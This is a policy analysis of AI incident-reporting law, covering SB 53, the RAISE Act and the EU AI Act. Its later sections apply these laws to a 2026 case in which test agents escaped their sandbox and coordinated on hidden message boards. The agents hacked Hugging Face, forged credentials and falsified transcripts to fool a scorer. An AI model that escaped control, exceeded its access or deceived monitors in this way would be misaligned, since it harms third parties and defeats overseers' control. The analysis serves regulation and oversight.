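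To avoid this problem, Arnold and Llerena propose that reporting should depend on what information is most likely to update the government's or the public's understanding of risks. An event would then count if it changed outsiders' estimate of the risk, so the fifty-first attempt would be reportable if the company had not disclosed the first fifty. They accept that some kinds of event may become less important to report once people understand them well. Their rule seems better for a system designed to inform the government, though it requires a company to guess what the government already knows.

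### How large an increase

A legislature that wanted to require more than just any increase in risk would have to choose how to measure the increase. It could set a threshold for the likelihood ratio, the absolute change in probability, or the change in expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. An event can meet one of these thresholds and miss another, as four invented events show. Two of them, the stolen weights and the shared password, come from the example above, with the harm valued at $1 billion.

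| Event | Probability before | Likelihood ratio | Probability after | Increase in percentage points | Increase in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | 0.1% | 1.1 | 0.11% | 0.01 | $0.1 million |
| Stolen weights | 0.1% | 10 | 0.99% | 0.89 | $8.9 million |
| Minor control failure in a model that criminals already use ($1 billion harm) | 20% | 1.1 | 21.6% | 1.6 | $15.7 million |
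| Theft of a model that could help cause a pandemic ($1 trillion harm) | 0.001% | 10 | 0.01% | 0.009 | $90 million |

Only the two thefts meet a likelihood ratio threshold of 3. Only the stolen weights and the control failure meet a threshold of half a percentage point, which excludes the theft that could lead to a pandemic. Only the control failure and the pandemic case meet a threshold of $10 million in expected loss, though the stolen weights fall just short. The shared password meets none of these thresholds.

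The likelihood ratio has the large practical advantage that a developer and a regulator can agree on it even if they disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Both might judge an event ten times more probable if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't, and each can then apply that ratio to their own starting estimate. The ratio's weakness is that it doesn't account for the stakes, so a tenfold rise in a negligible risk would be reportable. It is also hard to estimate, because there is no sample of AI catastrophes in which to count thefts.

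An absolute threshold is better at excluding negligible risks. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. But an absolute threshold gives developers an incentive to start with a low estimate. If a developer puts the probability of critical harm at one in a million, even an event with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would raise that estimate to only about 0.1%, which is too small an increase to meet a threshold of half a percentage point. Koessler and colleagues list the incentive to produce artificially low estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds. They also consider estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and recommend that companies rely mainly on thresholds for model capabilities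 when deciding whether to develop or release a system.

Expected loss is closest to what many risk specialists mean by "risk". *CENTRY* defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a period, and cites a similar definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that combines likelihood with the size of the consequences. The statutory phrase "risk of critical harm" fits this meaning less well. It most naturally refers to the probability that harm reaches the statutory minimum, which in the 2025 text is 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Suppose an event does not change the probability of an attack but raises the number of people the attack would kill from 200 to 10,000. The probability of critical harm stays the same, but the expected loss is much higher. A developer that followed the narrow meaning would have nothing to report. That is hard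 to defend as policy, so drafters have a reason to mention severity explicitly.

California's SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act use "materially" instead of a number. The amended RAISE Act does not define "material" or "materially". It also defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk", so deception is reportable only if it demonstrates a material increase in a risk that is itself material. A developer might conclude that a tenfold increase from 0.001% to 0.01% does not count because the risk is still too small to be material. An official might reply that a 0.01% chance of mass death is material.

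"Material" could mean large, or it could mean important enough to affect a decision. American securities law uses the second meaning, treating a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. By analogy, an increase in risk would be material if a reasonable developer or regulator might act differently because of it, for example by restricting the model or warning other companies. The second meaning suits a reporting rule better because it takes the stakes into account without requiring anyone to calculate an expected loss.

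Other industries can make such judgments against published limits. Koessler and colleagues cite the British nuclear regulator, which considers a plant's yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A rise from four to eight in ten million doubles the risk but leaves it broadly acceptable. A rise from nine to eleven in 100,000 is proportionally much smaller but makes the risk unacceptable. AI developers have published few limits that could be used this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it examined below 25% for defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders could verify.

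Arnold and Llerena consider "materially increased" the hardest part of the current definition to satisfy. They were writing about a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue that greater autonomous hacking skill increases risk, but that most other improvements in a model's capabilities do too. An event that caused limited damage and no injuries is also many steps away from the mass harm in the statute. Their argument implies that a material increase must exceed the increase that comes with ordinary progress, which raises the baseline problem again. An incident that shows a model to be no more dangerous than expected of a new model would be weak evidence of a material increase.

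### What "demonstrable" adds

If evidence is anything that raises a probability, an engineer's unease about a model could be evidence, at least if the engineer's feelings are usually right. The word "demonstrable" presumably excludes such unease. It could require evidence that the developer can share outside the company, that others can reproduce, or that would persuade an informed outsider.

The first of these requirements is the easiest to meet. A server log, a transcript of a model's actions or a ransom note from a thief would be enough. The report had to explain why the incident qualified, so it already needed some evidence that could be put into words.

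Reproducibility is a sensible requirement for evidence about a model's behavior. If an agent disables its monitoring once in a thousand runs, a second team's ability to reproduce the behavior is much better evidence than a single transcript. But reproducibility can't be a general requirement, because nobody can reproduce a theft, and the 2025 text lists theft as a reportable event. Elsewhere, the drafters set a similar standard for safety tests, which developers must record in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure.

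The most plausible of the stricter readings requires evidence that would persuade an outsider, but it is also the hardest to apply within three days. An outsider would want to know what the model can do, how it escaped or who took it, and whether the developer's other safeguards still work. Arnold and Llerena object to this kind of condition in the current laws. They argue that often nobody can tell whether an incident indicates increased risk without more information, and that the purpose of a report is to produce that information.

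SB 1047 required the increase in risk itself to be demonstrable, while the 2025 RAISE text required only demonstrable evidence of an increase. Such evidence can be solid without proving that risk increased. For example, a log showing a huge encrypted transfer from the server that holds the weights is demonstrable evidence, even though the transfer may turn out to have been a backup. The amended RAISE Act requires the deception to occur in a manner that "demonstrates" the increase, which sounds closer to proof. New York's reasonable-belief standard softens this requirement, but the developer must still reasonably believe that the increase was material.

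### Evidence that does not come from an incident

As Mowshowitz points out, this part of the 2025 definition has two conditions. The event had to provide evidence of increased risk, and it had to be one of the four listed kinds, from unrequested autonomous behavior to unauthorized use. Even very strong evidence would not have been enough if it came from another kind of event.

Suppose a developer tests a new model on the practical problems of growing and modifying viruses, expects it to do badly, and finds that it outperforms most specialists. The likelihood ratio for this result could easily be higher than for the theft of a weaker model. But the high score alone would not be a safety incident, because the model only answered the testers' questions, nobody stole it or used it without permission, and no control failed. If the model also broke out of the test environment, the escape would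 probably be autonomous behavior of the required kind, and the score would help explain why the escape was evidence of increased risk.

The 2025 text dealt with dangerous capabilities mainly through its rules on deployment. A large developer had to describe its testing procedure in a safety protocol, and it could not deploy a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. But the text's definition of "deploy" excludes training, developing and evaluating a frontier model, so a developer that had done only those things could have withheld an alarming test score. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would change this by having companies report unexpected information and signs of advanced capabilities in biology and hacking, even if nothing had gone wrong.

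## What counts as realized harm

Under a realized-harm trigger, a developer has to find out whether somebody died, fell ill or lost property and whether its model played a part, rather than estimate whether a stolen model has made catastrophe more likely. The main example is the European Union's AI Act, which since August 2025 has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

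### The case for requiring harm

People outside the company can often observe harm. If a patient dies, the hospital and the family know, and the police and the local newspaper may too. A regulator can compare a developer's reports with these records to find omissions. It is much harder to check whether a developer has reported all its evidence of increased risk, because most of that evidence is in its own logs and test results. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign the code of practice for the AI Act agree to look for incidents in police reports, news stories, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) addresses outside verification for a different definition. It requires the Department of Technology, when recommending changes to the definition of a frontier model, to consider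 whether outsiders can verify that a model meets it.

Harm is also easier to count than increased risk. An agency can add up deaths and repair bills across companies and years, but it cannot do the same for increases in risk if one developer compares its new model with its previous one and another compares its model with a world without AI.

A third advantage is the connection to liability. Courts have long decided whether a person suffered damage and whether the defendant caused it, so lawyers know how to argue about the facts in a report of harm. Signatories of the European code must report the resulting harm, the victims and the chain of events, which is much of what a victim would need to prove in court. This also gives developers a reason to deny that their model was involved. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, the code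 states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

A harm requirement limits what the state may demand. A company that can be fined for failing to report an incident should be able to tell when it must report, and the state has a weaker claim to the internal records of a company that has hurt nobody. Under a broad rule that requires reports based on evidence of increased risk, a developer might have to hand over details of its unpublished research and security weaknesses because of an event that harmed nobody.

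The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) makes a narrower argument of this kind. It explains a parallel duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission writes that the focus on serious incidents has "an important filtering function", because authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action from them. This is an argument for a severity threshold, but a legislature could also filter reports by requiring a large increase in risk. The argument supports defining incidents by harm only if companies and officials can sort harms by severity more reliably than risks by size. They probably can, given how little agreement there is on measuring AI risk.

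Arnold and Llerena object that if companies report only massive damage or loss of life, governments will learn little that they do not already know. Governments would already know about the deaths, but they could still learn from a report how a model was involved. Officials who know that a hospital's network failed, for example, may not know that the attackers used a particular model, and the developer's logs may be the only record of it. This also weakens the argument from outside observation, because a realized-harm trigger requires both harm and a link to a model, and outsiders who can see the harm often cannot see the link.

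### The European definition

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, an incident or malfunction involving an AI system is serious if it causes one of four kinds of harm, whether "directly or indirectly":

- someone's death or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

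Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises those developers. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns the models inside them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) address this gap by treating an incident or malfunction of a model as serious if it leads to any of the harms listed in Article 3(49). The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and since August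 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Which harms count, and how severe they must be

The European list of harms is longer than the American one and includes violations of rights, so a hiring system that excludes applicants because of their ethnicity can cause a serious incident without injuring anyone. The code counts serious mental harm as well as physical harm. The American definition, which California, New York and Illinois share, covers death, injury and very large property losses, and two of its four parts refer to "bodily injury".

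A legislature also has to decide how severe each kind of harm must be. The Commission's draft guidance contains the most detailed answers, although it concerns high-risk systems and not general-purpose models. Harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital or impairs a bodily function, even temporarily. Disruption to infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, which is a much stricter test. The Commission's examples include a power substation that would take years to replace and patient records that nobody can restore. A week-long blackout that damaged no equipment would presumably not qualify unless someone died or suffered serious harm as a result.

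EU cybersecurity law defines reportable incidents more broadly than the AI Act does. The NIS2 directive requires essential services to report an incident that has caused severe disruption or is capable of causing it. Under the Commission's guidance on the AI Act, such disruption counts as a serious AI incident only if it has occurred and is irreversible. A near miss at a power company could therefore be reportable under NIS2 but not under the AI Act.

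The draft's test for property damage is whether it leaves the property unfit for its intended use. The cost of repair is not decisive but should exceed 5% of the purchase price. This relative threshold gives odd results when prices differ greatly. Damage of €40 million to a €1 billion data center falls below it, while a broken €200 printer easily exceeds it. The Commission avoids the printer result by adding that seriousness also generally depends on the scale and monetary value of the harm, but it gives no figure.

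The article on rights does not contain the word "serious", but the Commission's draft interprets it to mean that only significant interference with rights on a large scale should be reportable. Elsewhere, the draft illustrates indirect causation with one person who cannot get a loan because a credit-scoring system has misjudged them. The causal link in that case is sufficient, but the case is probably too small to report.

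Requiring harm does not by itself make a rule precise. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the terms in Article 3(49), many of which the Act leaves undefined or describes vaguely. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* likewise describes the law as not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be.

### How close the causal link must be

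The Commission's draft uses a test familiar from liability law. A malfunction causes a harm if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have occurred without the malfunction. The cause can be indirect, even when a human makes the final decision. For example, if software misreads a scan and a doctor relies on it to choose the wrong treatment, the software has indirectly caused the patient's injury.

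The test is harder to apply when a human user means to do harm. Imagine a criminal who uses a model to write the code for a ransomware attack on a hospital, and a patient who dies because the hospital's systems are down. Criminals of this skill, let us say, succeed in 30% of such attacks without the model and 50% with it. Given that the attack succeeded, the probability that it would have failed without the model is

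(50% − 30%) / 50% = 40%.

This assumes that the model never causes an attack to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. On these numbers, the attack would probably have succeeded without the model, so the model fails the test. To pass, it would have to more than double the criminal's chance of success. A realized-harm trigger can therefore require estimating probabilities, but for one past event, for which investigators have evidence, rather than for a future catastrophe.

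The words "in its concrete form" help establish causation in some cases. If the criminal would have attacked a month later without the model, this patient would not have died, so the model counts as a cause. The words help less if the criminal asked two companies' models for the same code and received it from both. Either model would have been enough, so each company can argue that the patient would have died without its help. The American definition of catastrophic risk avoids this problem because a model only has to "materially contribute" to the harm.

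The European code sets a lower standard of proof. A developer has to report a death if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved in causing it, so a 40% probability would presumably be enough. The code also refers to the model's involvement without repeating the requirement of an incident or malfunction. That requirement could exclude some misuse, because the Commission's draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance. A model that writes malware because its developer never tried to prevent this has not deviated. Under that requirement, a developer whose filter failed would have to report the resulting harm, but might not have to if it had never built one.

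The draft limits developers' responsibility for what users do. Causation should cover intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, but not wrong and unexpected use. Developers routinely test whether their models can help with hacking, so ransomware is an expected misuse. The death would therefore probably count as a serious incident in Europe, but not under the American definition, because a human directed the attack. Even 60 deaths from the attack would not count under the American definition, but they would if the model had instead given expert-level help with a chemical weapon.

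### Harm that appears years later

Harm can take so long to appear that the evidence is gone by then. Suppose a model that helps hospitals read scans begins to miss small tumors in 2027. The developer notices a drop in accuracy, records it and corrects the fault. In 2033, doctors find that several patients have advanced cancers that the model missed. Under Article 3(49), the malfunction was not a serious incident in 2027, because it had not yet led to serious harm, and it became one only when that harm occurred.

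The European code's deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so the duty to report would still arise in 2033. But signatories need to keep incident records for only five years from the date of the record or of the serious incident, whichever is later. The developer could have deleted its 2027 note in 2032, a year before anyone knew it mattered. Signatories must keep descriptions of the model and its evaluations for ten years after releasing it, which would help investigators a little.

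The code warns that information about the events leading up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the developer becomes aware of the incident, and concludes that developers need to keep track of it beforehand. In effect, a company has to record hazards to be able to report harm, even if it never has to report the hazards themselves. Under the code, the AI Office receives data on near misses only as part of the report on a serious incident to which they seem connected.

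Harm that builds up slowly is harder to fit into the American definition, because the clause on catastrophic risk requires the deaths, injuries or damage to arise from a single incident. Tumors missed across many hospitals are probably not one incident.

### Damage to other people's computers

Most computer intrusions injure nobody. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, copies its files and leaves. The servers keep working, and the company spends €3 million investigating. On the Commission's reading, this probably isn't serious property damage, because the company can still use its servers. It also isn't an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the files contained the medical records of a million people, however, the theft might count as a large-scale breach of their right to privacy. Under the four listed harms, the developer's duty to report could therefore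 depend on what the files contained.

California's law treats intangible property as property, which presumably includes valuable data. But without death or injury, the loss must exceed $1 billion, so the law's definition excludes this intrusion and nearly all others like it, unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law specifies.

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines state that the reporting duty in Article 55 also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of the model's parameters. Such a breach does not have to cause any of the harms in Article 3(49). The code gives developers five days to report it. The code defines exfiltration as access to the weights, or their transfer out of secure storage, by an unauthorized person or by the model itself,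 so a breach could be reportable even if an intruder reached the weights without copying them.

The category less clearly covers a break-in at a company other than the developer. "Related to the model" could mean only attacks on the developer, or it could include attacks that the model carries out. The code favors the second reading, because it refers to breaches that the model's involvement led to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Reporting has also varied in practice. OpenAI sent the Commission an incident report after its agents used a German wiki as a notice board, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), but Euractiv reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident.

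The legal basis for the category could also be challenged. The Commission justifies it on the ground that a breach may have implications for a developer's other duties to reduce systemic risk and keep the model secure. A developer could reply that Article 3(49) requires harm, and that the code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing interpretations. The Commission could answer that Article 3(49) defines serious incidents only for AI systems, which leaves the Commission free to interpret the term for models. The Court of Justice would have to settle the question.

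If the Commission is right, the European regime for frontier models has a realized-harm trigger for most events and a separate rule for serious security breaches. Under the second rule, a developer whose weights are stolen does not have to show that catastrophe has become more likely, so it is not a risk-evidence trigger either. The July 2025 version of SB 53 similarly listed theft of weights as reportable in itself.

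### Events that one definition catches and another misses

The table applies the American definition and the Commission's reading of the European one to six invented events.

| Event | American definition | European definition |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that has escaped its developer's control steers a robot into a worker, who needs a bandage | Reportable | Probably not, unless the escape was itself a serious security breach |
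| An escaped agent permanently destroys $300 million worth of a company's data, injuring nobody | Not reportable | Reportable |
| A thief copies a model's weights and has not yet used them | Not reportable | Reportable within five days |
| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Reportable | Not in itself |
| A user makes a chemical weapon with a model's expert help and kills ten people | Not reportable | Reportable within ten days |
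| A model used in hiring rejects thousands of applicants because of their ethnicity | Not reportable | Reportable within 15 days |

The American thresholds in the first two rows look strange side by side. Once a developer has lost control of a model, a minor injury meets the threshold but a $300 million loss does not. The legislature may have wanted to treat physical injury differently from companies' financial losses, which is reasonable. But the $300 million loss is a much more worrying sign of danger than the minor injury.

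A broad risk-evidence trigger can miss harms that AI has already caused, so it does not replace a harm requirement. The relevant risk in the 2025 RAISE text is the risk of critical harm, which requires mass casualties or enormous damage. The rejected job applicants have suffered a real injustice that a regulator should hear about, but their rejection is about equally probable whether or not such a catastrophe is coming, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Even a death can be uninformative about the risk of catastrophe if it results from a well-understood fault and such deaths occur about as often as expected.

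Stolen model weights can be strong evidence of increased risk before they have harmed anyone. Job applicants can also be harmed without any evidence of increased risk. A legislature that wants reports of both kinds of incident has to include both triggers in its definition.

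## The 2026 agent break-ins under each definition

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to confine them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They injured nobody, but OpenAI called the event evidence of a new danger. Definitions that require harm therefore mostly classify it differently from those that require evidence of risk, although how California's definition applies is more debatable than the state's officials have suggested.

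### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. For the test, it had turned off the safeguards that its products use to block dangerous hacking, and it intended each agent to work alone without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, similar in scale to its public model GPT-5.6 Sol. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents that couldn't solve their tasks looked for ways to cheat, and they began to do this together.

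The trouble had started two months earlier, during training.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission; an internal team notices such activity late in the month |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after heavy agent activity crashes the service, and then repairs it |
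| 8 July | Agents in the hacking test set up a new message board and get back onto the internet |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers and collect credentials for its production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it connects to Hugging Face the next day |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

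METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a background paper for legislators, the California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The agents obtained a limited amount of private data. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. The agents then attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters.

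Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that OpenAI gave more details at a security conference on 5 August and published a technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. OpenAI's report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR could not investigate that failure because its agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and response. This matters for a reporting law because a deadline usually depends on what a developer knew and when.

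After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own hacking tests and found three similar cases. In each, Claude models had reached the internet through a misconfigured test environment and gained unauthorized access to an organization's systems. Meta also disclosed a similar incident.

### California's clauses on harm

California's SB 53 was in force in July 2026, but New York's amended RAISE Act was not. In the days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Arnold and Llerena went through the definition that the two laws share and found that the three clauses requiring harm did not apply:

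- **Weights.** This clause requires death or bodily injury. The agents injured nobody, and OpenAI's account describes break-ins to servers, with no mention of copied weights.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A model's evasion of its developer's control is among the kinds of conduct this clause covers, so the event was of the right kind but far too small.
- **Loss of control.** OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents for days, but this clause also requires death or bodily injury.

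The result for loss of control would probably have been different under the July 2025 version of SB 53, which also covered financial loss and property damage. Hugging Face presumably had to spend money investigating the attack and securing its systems.

### The clause on deception

The remaining clause, on deception, does not require harm. Arnold and Llerena divide it into three elements, and an event has to meet all of them.

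The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have done this, because they had got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

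The August reports partly answer that question. METR found that agents did extensive research on falsifying their transcripts, because they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some falsified output, all of it on a small scale. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that the falsifications were easily noticed tests of the technique, and that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the most severe examples, an agent submitted malicious code with a misleading description.

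On the August evidence, the event probably meets this element. On 13 July, agents forged administrator credentials for one of OpenAI's internal services, which looks like deception aimed directly at a control. OpenAI could argue that a scorer measures performance and is neither a control nor a form of monitoring, but companies also use transcripts to monitor their agents. It could also argue that fooling a scoring program is not deceiving the company. That argument seems weaker, because an employee who falsifies records that only a computer will read is still deceiving the employer.

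The deception must also occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". "This behavior" refers to the deception, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking of assigned targets. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the wording favors Arnold and Llerena, who disagree. The exclusion could not cover the May events anyway, because they happened during training.

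Arnold and Llerena argued that the hardest element to satisfy is that the deception must occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's later description of the incident makes this easier, because a regulator could cite it. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents, without proper safeguards, can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed.

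But the words "in a manner" also seem to require that the deception itself increase the risk. The alarming part of this incident was the hacking and the coordination among hundreds of agents, while the falsified transcripts were mostly trial runs. On a strict reading, a model that openly broke into a hundred companies would not meet the clause, and one that also told its developer a trivial lie might not meet it either. The strongest evidence that the deception itself increased risk is the forged credentials, which gave the agents more power over OpenAI's systems.

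### The official view

California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has been more definite. Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later added that the legislature did not mean the law to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

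Arnold and Llerena found only that coverage was "far from clear" and that the answer was "arguably" no. The office's position matters more in practice, because a developer could reasonably rely on it. But Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and METR published most of the evidence about deception, and Mission Local quotes no reasoning about the deception clause. The Assembly's background paper for the same hearing omits that clause and describes the duty as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. If officials had the same summary in mind, they may never have considered the only part of the definition that could apply.

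The attorney general, who can seek penalties under SB 53, has announced an investigation into the attack. He could interpret the definition differently from the emergency office.

The state can learn about such events in two other ways. Large developers must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months. An assessment made after the attack would presumably discuss it. Members of the public can also report incidents through the portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack there. But a quarterly summary is too slow to serve as a warning, and a victim may know little about the model that attacked it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible.

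### SB 1047 and the 2025 RAISE text

Neither SB 1047 nor the 2025 RAISE text took effect, so how they would have applied has to be inferred from their wording.

SB 1047 covered incidents that increase the risk of critical harm, but probably not those that only reveal it. Wiener told Mission Local that he believes the bill would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He may be right, but the bill's wording makes that harder to argue than he suggests. The attack was alarming mostly because of what it revealed about OpenAI's models, which were just as capable and just as inclined to cheat on 7 July as on 13 July. To bring the attack within the bill, a regulator would have to argue that the failure of OpenAI's controls itself raised the risk, because for several days hundreds of agents held credentials to other companies' systems and nobody at OpenAI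 was stopping them. That argument is reasonable for those days, but it is weaker for an escape that a developer notices and stops within a minute, even if that escape reveals just as much about the model.

The 2025 RAISE text probably covers the attack. The agents did things no user had requested, and OpenAI's technical controls failed badly, so the event fits two of the four listed kinds. The logs and transcripts are evidence that others can examine. They also seem to have changed OpenAI's assessment, since OpenAI wrote in its first disclosure that the incident implied "these theoretical capabilities do apply in real-world settings". The text required only evidence of an increased risk of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it would not be enough for OpenAI to object that stealing test data is far less harmful. Agents that can enter a well-defended company's production systems without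 being told to are presumably more likely to cause $1 billion in damage than agents that cannot.

The start of the 72-hour reporting period matters more than whether the attack was ultimately reportable. If OpenAI learned enough to require a report only on 20 July, when it linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, the report would have been due on 23 July, two days after the public announcement, and a regulator would have gained little time. If the security incident of 5 July had met the reporting standard, the report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. If the late-May observations had met it, the deadline would have passed about six weeks before the attack.

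Those earlier deadlines depend on someone recognizing the evidence. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had seen such activity in May. The 2025 text based its deadline on what "the developer" could reasonably believe, without settling whether the developer knows something when only one of its teams does. A company could miss the deadline in good faith because the people with the evidence never spoke to the people responsible for reporting. This is speculative, but a duty to report might have given OpenAI a reason to have those teams share information.

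### The European rules

The attack probably caused none of the four kinds of harm listed in Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act. A platform for hosting models is unlikely to be critical infrastructure, and the agents seem to have taken too little private data for a large-scale violation of rights. The better argument for reporting the attack relies on the European Commission's separate category of serious cybersecurity breaches.

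According to OpenAI's August account, the agents also took over one of OpenAI's own research clusters. If that cluster counts as the model's infrastructure, the breach would qualify whether or not that category includes attacks on companies other than the developer.

It is also unclear whether the Act's duties covered the model that did most of the hacking, because they apply to models that a company places on the European market and OpenAI never planned to release that one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which became widely available on 9 July, accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt. But agents running on it copied some private test data hosted on Hugging Face into a public dataset on the same platform, so OpenAI could not easily argue that the breach involved only an unreleased model. If the five days began on 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report.

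### The cases compared

The table adds four cases to the Hugging Face attack. One is the June 2026 access to a portal of Medicare, the federal health insurance program. The answers for this case are based on the assumption that the access injured nobody and involved no deception of a developer. Two other cases are invented. In one, a thief has copied the weights of a highly capable model but has not yet used them. In the other, an agent that runs an office building's doors ignores its developer's stop command because of a well-understood software fault, and a door breaks an employee's finger. The answers are inferences except where the table names someone's view.

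| Case | SB 1047 | 2025 RAISE text | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | EU rules, as the Commission reads them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | Arguable; Wiener says yes | Probably reportable | Probably not; California's emergency office says no, Arnold and Llerena say unclear | Probably reportable; Herbosch says yes |
| Anthropic's three intrusions | Arguable | Reportable if the failure of controls was critical | Not reportable, unless a model deceived Anthropic | Probably reportable as security breaches |
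| Medicare portal access | Doubtful | Depends on what it revealed about the agent | Not reportable | Depends on how serious the breach was and whose data it exposed |
| Stolen weights, no injury | Reportable | Reportable | Not reportable | Reportable |
| Broken finger | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable | Probably reportable |

The current American definition and the 2025 RAISE text lead to opposite results in both invented cases. A legislature might have good reasons to collect reports of broken fingers, but there is no obvious reason to prefer them to reports of stolen weights in a law about catastrophic risk.

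Anthropic's cases fit SB 53's deception clause less well than OpenAI's, because a model that reaches the internet through a misconfigured test does not have to deceive anyone. The misconfiguration still leaves other companies just as exposed, and regulators would probably want to know how often developers make this mistake.

### Proposals to change the trigger

Few of the proposals that followed the attack would change what triggers a report, and Arnold and Llerena's would change it most. At a minimum, they want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm has occurred. They would also make deception sufficient for a report but not necessary. Because these changes would produce more reports, Arnold and Llerena would keep most reports brief and give developers more time to report events like the Hugging Face attack. The narrower categories in today's laws would remain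 for more demanding duties.

Others have asked for disclosure in more general terms. The day after OpenAI's announcement, *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar had called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents". On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive said the law should force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Either rule would replace both triggers with a list of events, much as the July 2025 version of SB 53 did for stolen weights. Neither man seems to have proposed a threshold. Without one, a developer would have to disclose an agent's use of a single leaked password.

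The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI made its own request on 21 August, asking California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, make developers monitor those models for potential serious incidents, and require stronger security throughout development. These are mostly duties to monitor and secure models, so they would not by themselves make the Hugging Face attack reportable, although a developer that monitors its agents is more likely to find something to report.

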